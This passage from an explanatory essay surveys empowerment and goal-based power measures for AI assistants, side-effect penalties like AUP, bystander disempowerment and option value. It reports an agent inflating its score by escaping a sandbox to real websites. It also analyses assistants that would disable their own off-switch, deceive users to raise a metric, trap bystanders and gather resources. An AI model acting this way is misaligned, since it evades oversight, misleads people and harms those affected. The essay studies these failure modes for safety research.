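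The baseline was also weak. In the combination with the largest gain, the assistant without fine-tuning reached 17.0%. The results don't include the simulated programmer's performance without an assistant, so Empower may have helped the programmer or only hindered it less. The model that played the programmer had also written the training programs, which gave the assistant practice at predicting the same simulated person it would later help. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* keeps the 78% and 31% figures but drops the 192% and 38% figures.

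### Is predictable text unimportant?

Empower is linked to effective empowerment by an inequality and never calculates how much control a programmer has over the future. Under this inequality, the information that the next token carries about later text can't exceed that token's entropy. If an observer can predict what someone will type, typing it gives that person little influence by this measure. An assistant that writes it for them brings them sooner to a choice that might matter.

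However, the inequality does not hold in reverse. Text can be hard to predict and still make no difference, as when a programmer chooses between `total` and `result` for a variable name.

Predictable text can also matter a lot to someone who wants something unusual. Suppose Ruth is replying to the employer, and 95% of letters that begin like hers are acceptances. With η at 0.32, the assistant could write an acceptance for her as if it were boilerplate. She can delete it, but the assistant has filled in the one decision the letter is about. Better estimates of what most people write would not fix this, because the assistant would need to know how uncertain *Ruth's* answer is, or how much depends on it.

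An assistant that finishes predictable text does not add to the programs someone could eventually write, because with unlimited time a programmer can type any program without help. It increases their control only if time is short, when less typing lets them finish more. A direct test would give programmers different goals and the same deadline, then measure how many of them finished what they set out to build.

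### Measuring control from transcripts and in larger worlds

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* adapts ESR's estimate to text. Its method, EELMA, measures an AI agent's control over its own environment, but could in principle be applied to records of what people do. Counting states fails with text because two descriptions of the same state, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", would be counted separately. EELMA therefore first uses a language model to turn each description into a vector, so that descriptions with the same meaning end up close together. It then learns to match actions with what follows them, much as ESR does. In two small text games where the researchers could calculate the true values, the estimates ranked states in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.80 to 0.94).

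On three of four types of web-browsing task, agents with higher empowerment scores tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, but the correlation pooled over all the web tasks was only 0.39. One model did badly at tasks on a copy of Reddit but got a high score because it left the copy for real websites in 40% of its attempts. On customer-service tasks for a retailer, smaller models invented invalid commands, and the variety of error messages they got back counted as control. An assistant that maximized such a score for a person could raise it by giving them a different error message for every mistake.

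The estimate did pick out an important moment in a task where agents had to find a password and log in, averaging 0.27 bits when they entered valid login details and −0.09 when they entered invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure also shows the size of the estimation error. The paper acknowledges that more options are not always better, since one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones in a salary negotiation.

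In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate the control available from a state, rather than the control someone actually uses. Their agent learns many skills and checks how easily an observer could tell from the results which skill it was using. A state scores higher when the agent has more distinguishable skills available from it. A second policy then learns to seek high-scoring states. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, agents trained this way built shelters at night and made tools without any reward for doing so.

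These agents increase their own control, and here too someone must choose which changes count. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues counted only changes to what the agent was carrying. If they had included health, the agent could have raised its score by learning to injure itself. Using the method to help a person would also require knowing which skills that person could carry out from each state. An agent in a game can learn this by trying the skills repeatedly, but Ruth doesn't have time to try hundreds of careers before Friday.

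## Measuring power by the goals a person could attain

Empowerment measures a person's influence over the future, whether or not they can use it to get what they want. A goal-based measure evaluates how well the person would do at each goal on a list of possible goals. Researchers first used this approach to protect an AI agent's own abilities and later applied it to people's abilities.

### Penalizing changes in an agent's abilities

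A factory robot may break an expensive machine because its designers forgot to penalize breakage. They can correct the robot's reward function afterwards, but the machine stays broken. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a safeguard that doesn't require anyone to list what the robot might break. The robot does its task while keeping its ability to pursue other goals about the same. The hope is that this will preserve its ability to do whatever the corrected goal requires.

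How well an agent could do at a goal, if it started pursuing that goal now, is its *attainable utility*. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) gives the agent n extra goals and penalizes any change in its attainable utility for them:

$$\text{penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\right|$$

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and pursued that goal from then on. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step. The agent subtracts a scaled version of the penalty from its ordinary reward R:

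$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose a robot with two extra goals could earn 10 on the first and 6 on the second if it did nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner, where it would be permanently stuck, would reduce what the robot could earn on the first goal to 4 and leave the second unchanged. The penalty is 6, or 37.5% of the 16 it could earn in total by doing nothing. With λ at its default of 0.67, the robot loses about 0.25 points of reward for pushing the crate, so a detour is better if it loses less reward than that.

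*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which avoids the problems of two simpler comparisons. An agent that compares the world with its starting state will take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. An agent that compares the world with one in which it never acted will save a vase from falling off a belt, collect its reward, and then put the vase back to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment can still miss damage, however. A car on a winding road would crash if its driver did nothing, so a robot driver would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

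Krakovna and colleagues' own measure, *relative reachability*, uses states instead of goals. If R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from state s to state x, the penalty for being in s instead of the comparison state s′ is

$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

which is the average loss of reachability over all states. Breaking a hundred vases therefore costs more than breaking one.

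This formula ignores gains in ability, while AUP penalizes both gains and losses. Penalizing gains is useful when the agent is about to be switched off. Escaping shutdown would leave the agent able to do much more than if it did nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from escaping. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains also discourages useful changes.

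Turner and colleagues compared the methods in five small grid worlds:

| World | Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Offset | Saving a vase, then putting it back to break | Passed | Failed | Passed |
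| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Relative reachability failed the Correction test because it ignored gains, and it failed the Offset test because the version tested compared the world with one in which the agent never acted. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests if it made the same choices as AUP on both points.

The extra goals in these tests were random and had nothing to do with crates or vases. The researchers normally used 30, but five were enough in a version that learned by trial and error (though it failed the Correction test at the normal setting). Random goals can work because the abilities needed for different goals overlap, so a crate stuck in a corner gets in the way of many goals at once.

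*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP with a single extra goal in SafeLife, a game with billions of states and fragile patterns that the agent can disturb. On one task, the AUP agent caused 39% as many side effects as an ordinary agent and earned 11% more reward. On another, it avoided only a quarter of the side effects. With λ set too high, the agent stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts during use, and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

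### Protecting the person's abilities instead

Suppose Ruth's assistant changes the password to her email account and doesn't tell her the new one. Ruth can no longer answer the employer, but AUP and relative reachability would barely penalize the assistant, because it can still do nearly everything it could do before. Both methods protect "the agent's own options," as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) puts it.

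Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, replaced the agent's abilities with those of others. Their agent has a list of value functions V, each of which gives how well someone else would do from a given state, and a probability P(V) for each. When the agent finishes its task in state s′, it receives a bonus of

$$\gamma\,\alpha\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

where γ is the discount factor and α, the "caring coefficient", sets how much others count. This bonus rewards the agent for expanding what others can achieve. A second version replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent then loses by making others worse off than they were at the start but gains nothing by making them better off, which is closer to option preservation.

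In one simulation, two agents each had to build a box in a factory that had only one key. With α at zero, the first agent took the key with it when it left. It scored −24, and the second agent, unable to finish, scored −123. Returning the key would lower the first agent's score by 1 point and raise the second's by 90, so any α above 1/90 was enough to make the first agent return it. With α above 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, which lowered its own score by another 8 points and raised the second's by 8.

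Because the bonus is an average, a gain on one goal can make up for a loss on another. *Non-obstruction* is a stricter condition that rules this out. An assistant is non-obstructive for a set of goals if switching it on leaves the person no worse off for any of them:

$$V_g(\text{on})\ \ge\ V_g(\text{off})\quad\text{for every goal } g \text{ in the set}$$

Here V_g is how well the person would do if they had goal g and pursued it in their usual way. An assistant that accepts the job for Ruth helps her if she wants to move but obstructs her if she wants to stay. One that gets her two more weeks to decide obstructs neither goal.

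How useful the condition is depends on which goals it covers and on what would happen if the assistant were off. Almost any irreversible step rules out some goal, so no useful assistant could satisfy the condition for every conceivable one. If the employer was going to withdraw Ruth's offer anyway, an assistant that loses it for her still counts as non-obstructive. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analyse non-obstruction alongside a condition they call shutdown instructability, which they prove is enough for people to keep their autonomy and avoid harm from the system.

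### Heitzig and Potham's measure for one person

Non-obstruction is a yes-or-no test, so it can't rank two assistants that both pass. Heitzig and Potham put a number on a person's goal-based power in two steps. They treat a goal g as a set of states in which the person has what they want, such as all the states in which Ruth works in the other city. The first step is to find the person's capability C for each goal:

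$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state outside } g\\[2pt] \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The average is over the possible next states s′, given how the person would act if they had that goal and how the assistant and everyone else behave. C is therefore the probability of success, discounted for the time it takes. If Ruth would start the new job in two weeks with probability 0.8, and γ is 0.9 per week, her capability for that goal is 0.8 × 0.9², or about 0.65.

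The second step combines the capabilities into a number of bits:

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, and the higher it is, the more the measure favours reliable success. If we count only the rooms as goals and ignore discounting, then at ζ = 2 the four unreliable doors, which work 70% of the time, score log₂(4 × 0.49), or about 0.97 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit for two reliable doors. The unreliable doors score higher if ζ is below about 1.94, and at ζ = 1 they would score 1.49 bits. The ranking, which seemed debatable for channel capacity, therefore depends here on what value of ζ someone chooses.

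Unlike channel capacity, this measure drops if someone scrambles the doors, because the person's capability for every room is zero until they learn the new arrangement. For the same reason, an assistant that increases goal-based power should label its buttons and make binding promises about how it will respond to commands. Heitzig and Potham prove a version of this result for a single, perfectly rational person.

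They derive the formula for I from seven requirements. The first four, which include treating all goals alike and ignoring goals the person can't attain, together imply that the measure is a sum of separate contributions from each goal. The fifth is that power rises when some capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so each contribution must grow faster than C does. The sixth is that delaying every goal equally never changes which of two situations gives more power, so each contribution must be C raised to a fixed exponent. The seventh, which produces the logarithm, is that power in unrelated parts of life adds up. If Ruth can choose any of four jobs and, separately, either of two flats, she has eight combinations, and her 3 bits of power are the sum of 2 bits for the jobs and 1 bit for the flats.

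The fifth requirement is the easiest to dispute. Suppose Ruth has a 50% chance of success in each of two careers. If an assistant raises her chance in the first to 70% by lowering her chance in the second to 30%, the sum of the squares rises from 0.50 to 0.58. The assistant would count this as an improvement even if she wanted the second career. The case for setting ζ at 2 is also weak. Heitzig and Potham argue that this value makes the scale symmetric, because complete control over k outcomes then scores log₂ k and pure chance scores −log₂ k. But symmetry doesn't determine how many options a person should give up for reliability.

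Treating all goals alike also has a drawback. If the assistant causes Ruth to lose her job and finds her an equally attainable one that she would hate, her goal-based power stays the same. Krakovna and colleagues rejected a penalty based on falling empowerment for a similar reason, since an agent could destroy one possibility, open another and avoid the penalty. Relative reachability computed for Ruth would reflect the loss, and so would non-obstruction if keeping her original job was among the goals.

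For a single choice by a perfectly rational person, with ζ = 1 and each outcome counted as a goal, goal-based power is never lower than channel capacity. The four unreliable doors fit this, with 1.49 bits against 0.64. For higher values of ζ, Heitzig and Potham prove that goal-based power is at least

$$\max_{p(a)}\big[\,I(A;S)-(\zeta-1)\,H(S\mid A)\,\big]$$

which is mutual information minus a charge for unpredictable results. The guarantee fails once people make mistakes, because goal-based power falls and channel capacity does not.

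### How many options to offer

People have limited attention and don't always pick the best option, which economists call *bounded rationality*. Heitzig and Potham represent it with a noisy chooser. Suppose a person wants one of k options, each of which leads reliably to a different goal. The option they want gets a weight of e^β and every other option gets a weight of 1, so they pick the right one with probability

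$$p=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}$$

If β is 0 they choose at random, and if it is very large they almost never make a mistake. Their goal-based power is log₂(k·p^ζ). Each new option adds a goal they could attain but makes them more likely to miss all the others. The two effects balance when

$$k=\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best number is about 6. (The value of β is only an illustration, not an estimate for real people.)

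| Options | Chance of picking the one wanted | Goal-based power (bits) | Channel capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 24 | 24% | 0.50 | 4.58 |
| 48 | 14% | −0.17 | 5.58 |

An assistant maximizing channel capacity would keep adding options forever, while one maximizing goal-based power would stop at six options and would rate a person with 41 or more below someone with no choice.

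But shortening the menu to this limit can make the person less likely to get what they want. Suppose 24 jobs are open and Ruth is equally likely to want any of them. If the assistant shows her all 24, she picks the one she wants 24% of the time. If it shows her six at random, the job she wants is on the list only a quarter of the time, and her overall chance of picking it is about 15%. With ζ = 2, the assistant would still show her six, because a few fairly reliable goals score higher than many less reliable ones. At ζ = 1 there is no limit, however noisy the person's choices are.

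The best number of options also rises with β, from about 2 when β is 1 to about 19 when β is 3. The formula assumes that every wrong option is equally tempting and that mistakes depend only on the number of options. Someone who can sort 24 jobs by salary and distance from home doesn't choose that way. The result shows how an assistant with this objective would treat a noisy chooser, but it isn't evidence that long menus harm real people.

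### What the assistant has to get right

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, trained a simulated robot on an earlier version of the measure. A locked door kept a simulated person out of part of a grid, and every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing which square the person wanted to reach. The goals to count are obvious in a world this small, but a real assistant would need a list of possible goals, a model of how the world works and a model of how people behave, any of which could be wrong.

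The list of goals brings back the problem of the remote control and the passport, because the remote still scores higher if every channel and every country counts as a goal. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others, and suggest making every state in the world model a goal so that nobody has to write a list. But in their 2025 paper, they warned that single-state goals cause problems when the model becomes more detailed. Suppose the model starts to record whether it is raining, and the chance of rain is 50%. Each destination Ruth could reach for certain becomes two goals, one wet and one dry, and she attains each half the time. With ζ = 2, the pair contributes 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 where the single goal contributed 1. Ruth's measured power falls by one bit, although only the model has changed.

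If the assistant's world model is wrong, it can count options that a person doesn't have. If the assistant thinks employers nearly always grant extensions, it may ask for one and lose Ruth the job. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a model that is convenient but inaccurate. As a partial safeguard, their assistant favours high-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one, since the score will also miss some aspects of power. They call for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach.

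An assistant that misjudges how well a person chooses can offer too few options or too many. Suppose a person's true β is 2. If the assistant thinks it is 1, it will offer two options, and the person will have 0.63 bits instead of a possible 1.09. If it thinks β is 3, it will offer 19 options, and they will have 0.69 bits. If it thinks β is 4, it will offer 54, and they will have −0.31 bits. An underestimate is also hard to detect from the person's choices, because someone who only ever sees two options can't show that they could have handled six. Instead of adjusting the number of options, the assistant could make the decision easier, since β can vary with the situation. For example, Ruth may choose better among six jobs after a night's sleep than among two at midnight.

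The assistant's estimate of its own usefulness also affects whether it lets people switch it off. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, an assistant with a pause button and a destroy button usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. In one calculation, the person has 100 bits of power with the assistant's help and 90 without it. The assistant then keeps the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven. AUP penalizes gains in ability so that an agent won't resist being switched off. An assistant that maximizes a person's power has a reason to resist, which grows stronger the more it overrates its own help.

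## Whose options count when several people are affected

An assistant can give its user more control by taking it from someone else. Suppose Ruth's office has four meeting rooms, and her assistant books all four for Thursday afternoon so that she can choose one at the last minute. She has 2 bits of choice about where to meet, and her colleague Omar has none. With two rooms each, they would both have 1 bit. An objective that counts only Ruth's options gives the assistant no reason to leave a room for Omar.

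Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, which they later revised as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study this problem. They call Omar a *bystander*, meaning someone an assistant affects but does not work for. An assistant disempowers a bystander if it leaves them with less empowerment than some reference assistant would:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A) > 0$$

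Here J_B is the bystander's expected empowerment over time, π_A is the assistant's policy, and π_ref is the policy of the reference assistant, which might do nothing or move at random. The choice of reference matters because Ruth's assistant disempowers Omar compared with an assistant that does nothing, but not compared with one that already takes every room.

Their theorem concerns actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. If the assistant takes such actions more often than the reference does, and the resulting losses exceed anything the bystander gains from the assistant's other behaviour, the assistant disempowers the bystander. Suppose the assistant closes a corridor four more times than the reference would, and each closure reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least half a bit. If its other differences in behaviour give the bystander at most 1 bit, the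 bystander loses at least 1 bit overall. The theorem mostly adds up losses and gains, and it doesn't establish how often an assistant will face such trade-offs and accept them.

### Blocked corridors in small grids

Yang and colleagues built grid worlds in which a user, a bystander and an assistant share a space with movable boxes. The user and the bystander never compete for reward, and both can stand on the goal square at once.

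In one hand-designed grid, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway, which trapped the bystander. Stepping aside without pushing the box would have helped the user just as much. The assistant could have pulled the box back afterwards, but its objective did not reward doing so. In another grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more often as training went on. The results were similar whether the assistant maximized an estimate of the user's empowerment, the spread of the user's possible futures, or either of two measures of the states the user could reach.

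The revised paper tests 400 generated layouts and adds an assistant that infers the user's goal and helps achieve it. The table gives the share of layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander. The ranges cover assistants with different abilities.

| What the assistant pursues | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| The user's empowerment | 27% | 56% |
| The user's inferred goal | 49% | 96% |

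The two objectives diverge as the assistant gains abilities. An assistant that pursues one goal needs only one clear route, so it loses nothing by shutting the bystander out of the rest of the grid, and each new ability gives it another way to do so. An assistant that maximizes empowerment has to keep many squares within the user's reach, and the bystander can often use those squares too. In these layouts, ignoring the user's goal did less harm to bystanders than pursuing it, although the first version of the paper concluded that objectives that ignore a person's goals aren't inherently safer.

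The rates don't show how often this would happen in a real office or hospital. The program that generated the layouts boxed the user in at the start and kept the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so the user had a lot to gain and the bystander had a lot to lose. The simulated people also followed fixed rules for finding the shortest route to their goals, and they couldn't ask the assistant to move the box or agree to take turns in the hallway.

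Real people adapt, and sometimes they benefit. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had language-model agents and people choose between roads with limited capacity. When a message warned that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the emptier road. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44, so someone who sent an agent would have done worse on average than someone who chose for themselves. The people's advantage depended on having an emptier road to take, whereas Omar has no fifth meeting room to switch to.

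### Adding the bystander's control to the objective

The simplest remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 variations of one grid that differed only in where they placed the goal and a key that each person had to collect first. An assistant that maximized the user's empowerment alone disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant couldn't push the box there.

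The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward went up, but the user's was significantly lower than with the user-only assistant. Some of that drop may be unavoidable, since Ruth loses two rooms if she has to share four. In the one layout with detailed results, both people still did better than with an assistant that moved at random.

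But adding up bits doesn't settle who should get what. The total is 2 bits whether Ruth has all four rooms or she and Omar have two each. A joint score also counts trivial outcomes, just as a single person's score counts television channels. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that agents can raise their empowerment by exchanging arbitrary messages.

A joint objective also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which gets harder as their number grows. Giving Omar his own assistant might avoid this problem, but joint empowerment isn't necessarily maximized when each agent maximizes its own, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* notes. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats other agents' actions as noise that reduces one's own control. In its simulation of two agents joined by a tendon, agents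 of similar strength cooperated, while a stronger agent dominated a weaker one. If assistants behaved the same way, the person with the better assistant would get the rooms.

The office could instead limit everyone to one booking at a time. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) suggests caps and priority queues for cases where the agents of well-resourced users take all the appointment slots. With a cap, no assistant has to estimate Omar's empowerment, but someone has to run the booking system and foresee the problem.

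### A score that favours the least powerful

Another approach is to build fairness into the score. One objective from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues rewards the agent according to the prospects of whoever would be worst off. It multiplies each person's prospects by a caring coefficient before comparing them. If the prospects are positive, a higher coefficient makes someone look better off, so the agent is *less* likely to help them.

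Heitzig and Potham take everyone into account but give more weight to people with little power. If I_h is person h's goal-based power in bits, the aggregate is

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the score favours the least powerful. When ξ is 1, a person who can reliably attain k goals contributes 1/k to the sum, and a larger sum means a lower score. Someone with one such goal contributes 1, someone with two contributes ½, and someone with sixteen contributes 1/16.

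| First person | Second person | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 bits | 1 bit | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 1 bit | 1 bit | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 bits | 0 bits | 1.06 | −0.09 |
| 2 bits | 0 bits | 1.25 | −0.32 |

The first, second and fourth rows each total 4 bits, but their scores differ by more than a bit. Sharing the meeting rooms scores 0, and letting Ruth have them all scores −0.32.

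Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from requirements like those behind their measure for one person, except that the score must treat all people alike, rather than all goals alike. The score also must not change if someone with unlimited power joins the group. To make it averse to inequality, they need one of two further requirements. The first is that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one always improves the score. The second is that some losses are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up for.

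### Is so much aversion to inequality defensible?

For people with many options, the formula is fairly moderate. Heitzig and Potham (2025) calculate that when ξ is 1, giving two more options to someone with 20 is enough to compensate for taking one from another person with 20. Giving five more to someone with 40 is also enough.

It is much stricter when someone has almost no options. If two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one can make up for reducing the other to zero, because the person with no choice then contributes 1 to the sum, as much as both together contributed before. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea that everyone is entitled to some choices of their own.

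That defence is plausible for two people. Having zero bits means having no influence over *anything* the measure counts, which is much worse than having no meeting room. But with ξ at 1, the protection fails once there are three people. If each has 1 bit, the assistant can take away one person's last choice and still raise the score by giving each of the others more than four options. This is a weak right, because large enough gains for two other people override it. A higher ξ protects against larger groups. At 2, the gains of three others can't make up for the loss, and at 10, the gains of 1,023 others can't. Protecting everyone in a city would require a still higher ξ, but raising ξ brings the assistant closer to helping only the worst-off person.

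The formula can also give too much priority to the people with the least power. With ξ at 1, raising a powerless person from zero to 0.1 bits reduces the sum by about 0.067, while giving unlimited power to someone who has 16 options reduces it by only 0.0625. The assistant would therefore choose the barely noticeable improvement, even if it took years of work. Some people would accept this in order to put the powerless first, but few would buy a personal assistant that followed the rule, because it would spend most of its time on strangers.

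The score also falls whenever a person with limited power joins the population. Two people with 2 bits each give a score of 1, and three give about 0.42. An assistant that counted people this way would have a reason to discourage births, and it would count some deaths as improvements if people dropped out of the sum when they died. Keeping the dead in the sum at zero bits would fix the problem with deaths but not the one with births. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics and disputes about who counts as human.

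Heitzig and Potham also mention a more modest use of the measure, in which the assistant works for its user but may not take actions expected to reduce aggregate human power in the long run. Ruth's assistant could then focus on Ruth, and the constraint would count against taking all four rooms if she and Omar had been sharing them. This avoids making every assistant responsible for the whole population. However, they warn that such constraints may be impossible to satisfy. If the office closed three of its rooms, people might lose power whatever the assistant did.

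### The assistant's own power

Neither the joint objective nor P includes the assistant's own power, so an assistant can become much more powerful without lowering its score. An assistant with more money, computing power and access to other people's systems can usually do more for its users, which gives it a reason to gather all three. Heitzig and Potham say their objective could widen the gap between the power of AI systems and that of individual people. In their example, an assistant does research and shares all its findings with people who can understand only some of them, so everyone gains power but the assistant gains the most. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people also become more powerful.

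One reason it may be a problem is that the assistant may later stop sharing. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models several AIs that each decide how much of their resources to give to people. An AI that cares about people benefits when any AI gives to them, so each would rather another did the giving. If AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, the ones that give least grow fastest. The human share then falls, and it can fall further if the least caring AI cares less. The result depends on AIs growing this way, which laws or owners could change by limiting what an AI may keep.

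An assistant could also increase people's power by deceiving them. Suppose Ruth and Omar would each release rooms they don't need if they expected the other to do the same, but neither expects this. An assistant could falsely tell each of them that the other always releases spare rooms. Both would then start releasing theirs and have more rooms to choose from, so P would rise. Heitzig and Potham list such manipulation as a possible effect, and suggest penalizing the assistant for any gap between what people believe about one another's behaviour and what the assistant predicts they will do.

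Assistants without this objective already risk distorting users' beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* found a severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, though the rate was higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

Heitzig and Potham propose that the assistant plan as if, at every step, it had a small chance of starting to act at random or to minimize human power. This is meant to keep people from depending on it too heavily. The chance of random behavior gives it a reason to make sure Ruth can still book a room without it. The chance that it will minimize human power also gives it a reason to limit its own resources, since they could later be used against her. How cautious it is would depend on the probability its designers choose.

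## Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

An assistant that put off every irreversible step would preserve Ruth's options but get little done for her. Economists have worked out when waiting is worth the delay, starting with decisions about whether to develop wild land. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still build a dam there next year, but once it has flooded the valley, it can't restore what was there.

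Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the usual method of analysis undervalues leaving land alone when developing it is irreversible and the decision-maker expects to learn more about what it is worth. Analysts usually replaced each uncertain benefit with its average and picked the plan with the highest total, which left out the value of being able to decide after learning more. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, made the same argument, which holds even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, acknowledges that he, like other analysts, continued to use averages.

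### A flat above a possible nightclub

Suppose Ruth takes the job and finds a flat in the other city, with a two-year lease she can't break. On Thursday the council will decide whether to allow a nightclub on the ground floor, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Compared with her next-best flat, this one is worth 10 to her if the council refuses and −8 if it agrees. The landlord will hold the flat until Friday for a non-refundable fee, which costs her 2 on the same scale.

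| Ruth's plan | No nightclub | Nightclub | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign today | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| Pay to wait, then sign only if there is no nightclub | 8 | −2 | 3 |
| Pay to wait, then sign without hearing the decision | 8 | −10 | −1 |

If the assistant waits and acts on the council's decision, she gets 3 on average. An assistant working from today's averages would sign now instead, because signing gives her 1 and taking the other flat gives her 0. Judged by those averages, waiting seems only to turn a gain of 1 into a loss of 1.

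*Quasi-option value* is the gain from learning, given that she waits. Here it is 3 − (−1) = 4. In general,

$$\text{QOV}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_x v(x,\theta)\Big]-\max_x\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(x,\theta)\big]$$

where v(x, θ) is the value of waiting and then choosing x, if the facts turn out to be θ. In the first term she chooses after learning the facts, and in the second she chooses before. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns the facts can still choose as they would have done without them.

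Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe this quantity as a tax that corrects the decisions of someone who ignores learning. Such a person values signing at 1 and waiting at −1. A tax of 4 on signing lowers its value to −3, so waiting is better by 2, which is the correct margin. The side-effect penalties that Turner and colleagues tested also discourage irreversible steps, but they stay the same whether or not anyone expects to learn more.

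### Why Dixit and Pindyck's figure is lower

Business investment often resembles Ruth's lease. As Pindyck noted in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), firms usually can't get their money back, but they can wait for news before spending it. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book treats the chance to invest as a financial option, which is a right, but not a duty, to buy something at a set price. Their option value is the best Ruth can do if she can wait, minus the best she can do if she must sign now or never. That is 3 − 1 = 2, half the quasi-option value.

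The two figures differ because quasi-option value measures only what the news adds if she waits, while Dixit and Pindyck's figure also subtracts what she loses through the delay. Signing today is worth 1 and waiting without learning is worth −1, so she loses 2 through the delay alone, and Dixit and Pindyck's figure is 4 − 2 = 2. Mensink and Requate proposed this split in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (2005), which corrected Fisher's claim that the two values are the same. Fisher had subtracted one maximum from another and cancelled the terms they shared. For Ruth, the subtraction gives max(1, 3) − max(1, −1) = 2, but cancelling the 1s would give 3 − (−1) = 4.

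*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that quasi-option value differs from the value of the information to the decision as a whole. For example, the council's announcement improves Ruth's overall prospects by only 2, because without it she would have signed today and never paid the fee.

A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify waiting. If the landlord charged 5, waiting would be worth 0 and signing today would still be worth 1. The quasi-option value would remain 4, because she pays the fee whether or not she learns anything, but Dixit and Pindyck's value would fall to zero. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, considers Dixit and Pindyck's value the simpler guide to action, since a positive value means waiting is better and a value of zero means the choice can be made by the ordinary average. Quasi-option value is more useful for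 seeing where the gain comes from. Readers also have to check which value a writer means, because the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the name for the gain over the better of acting now and never acting, which for Ruth is 2.

### When waiting pays

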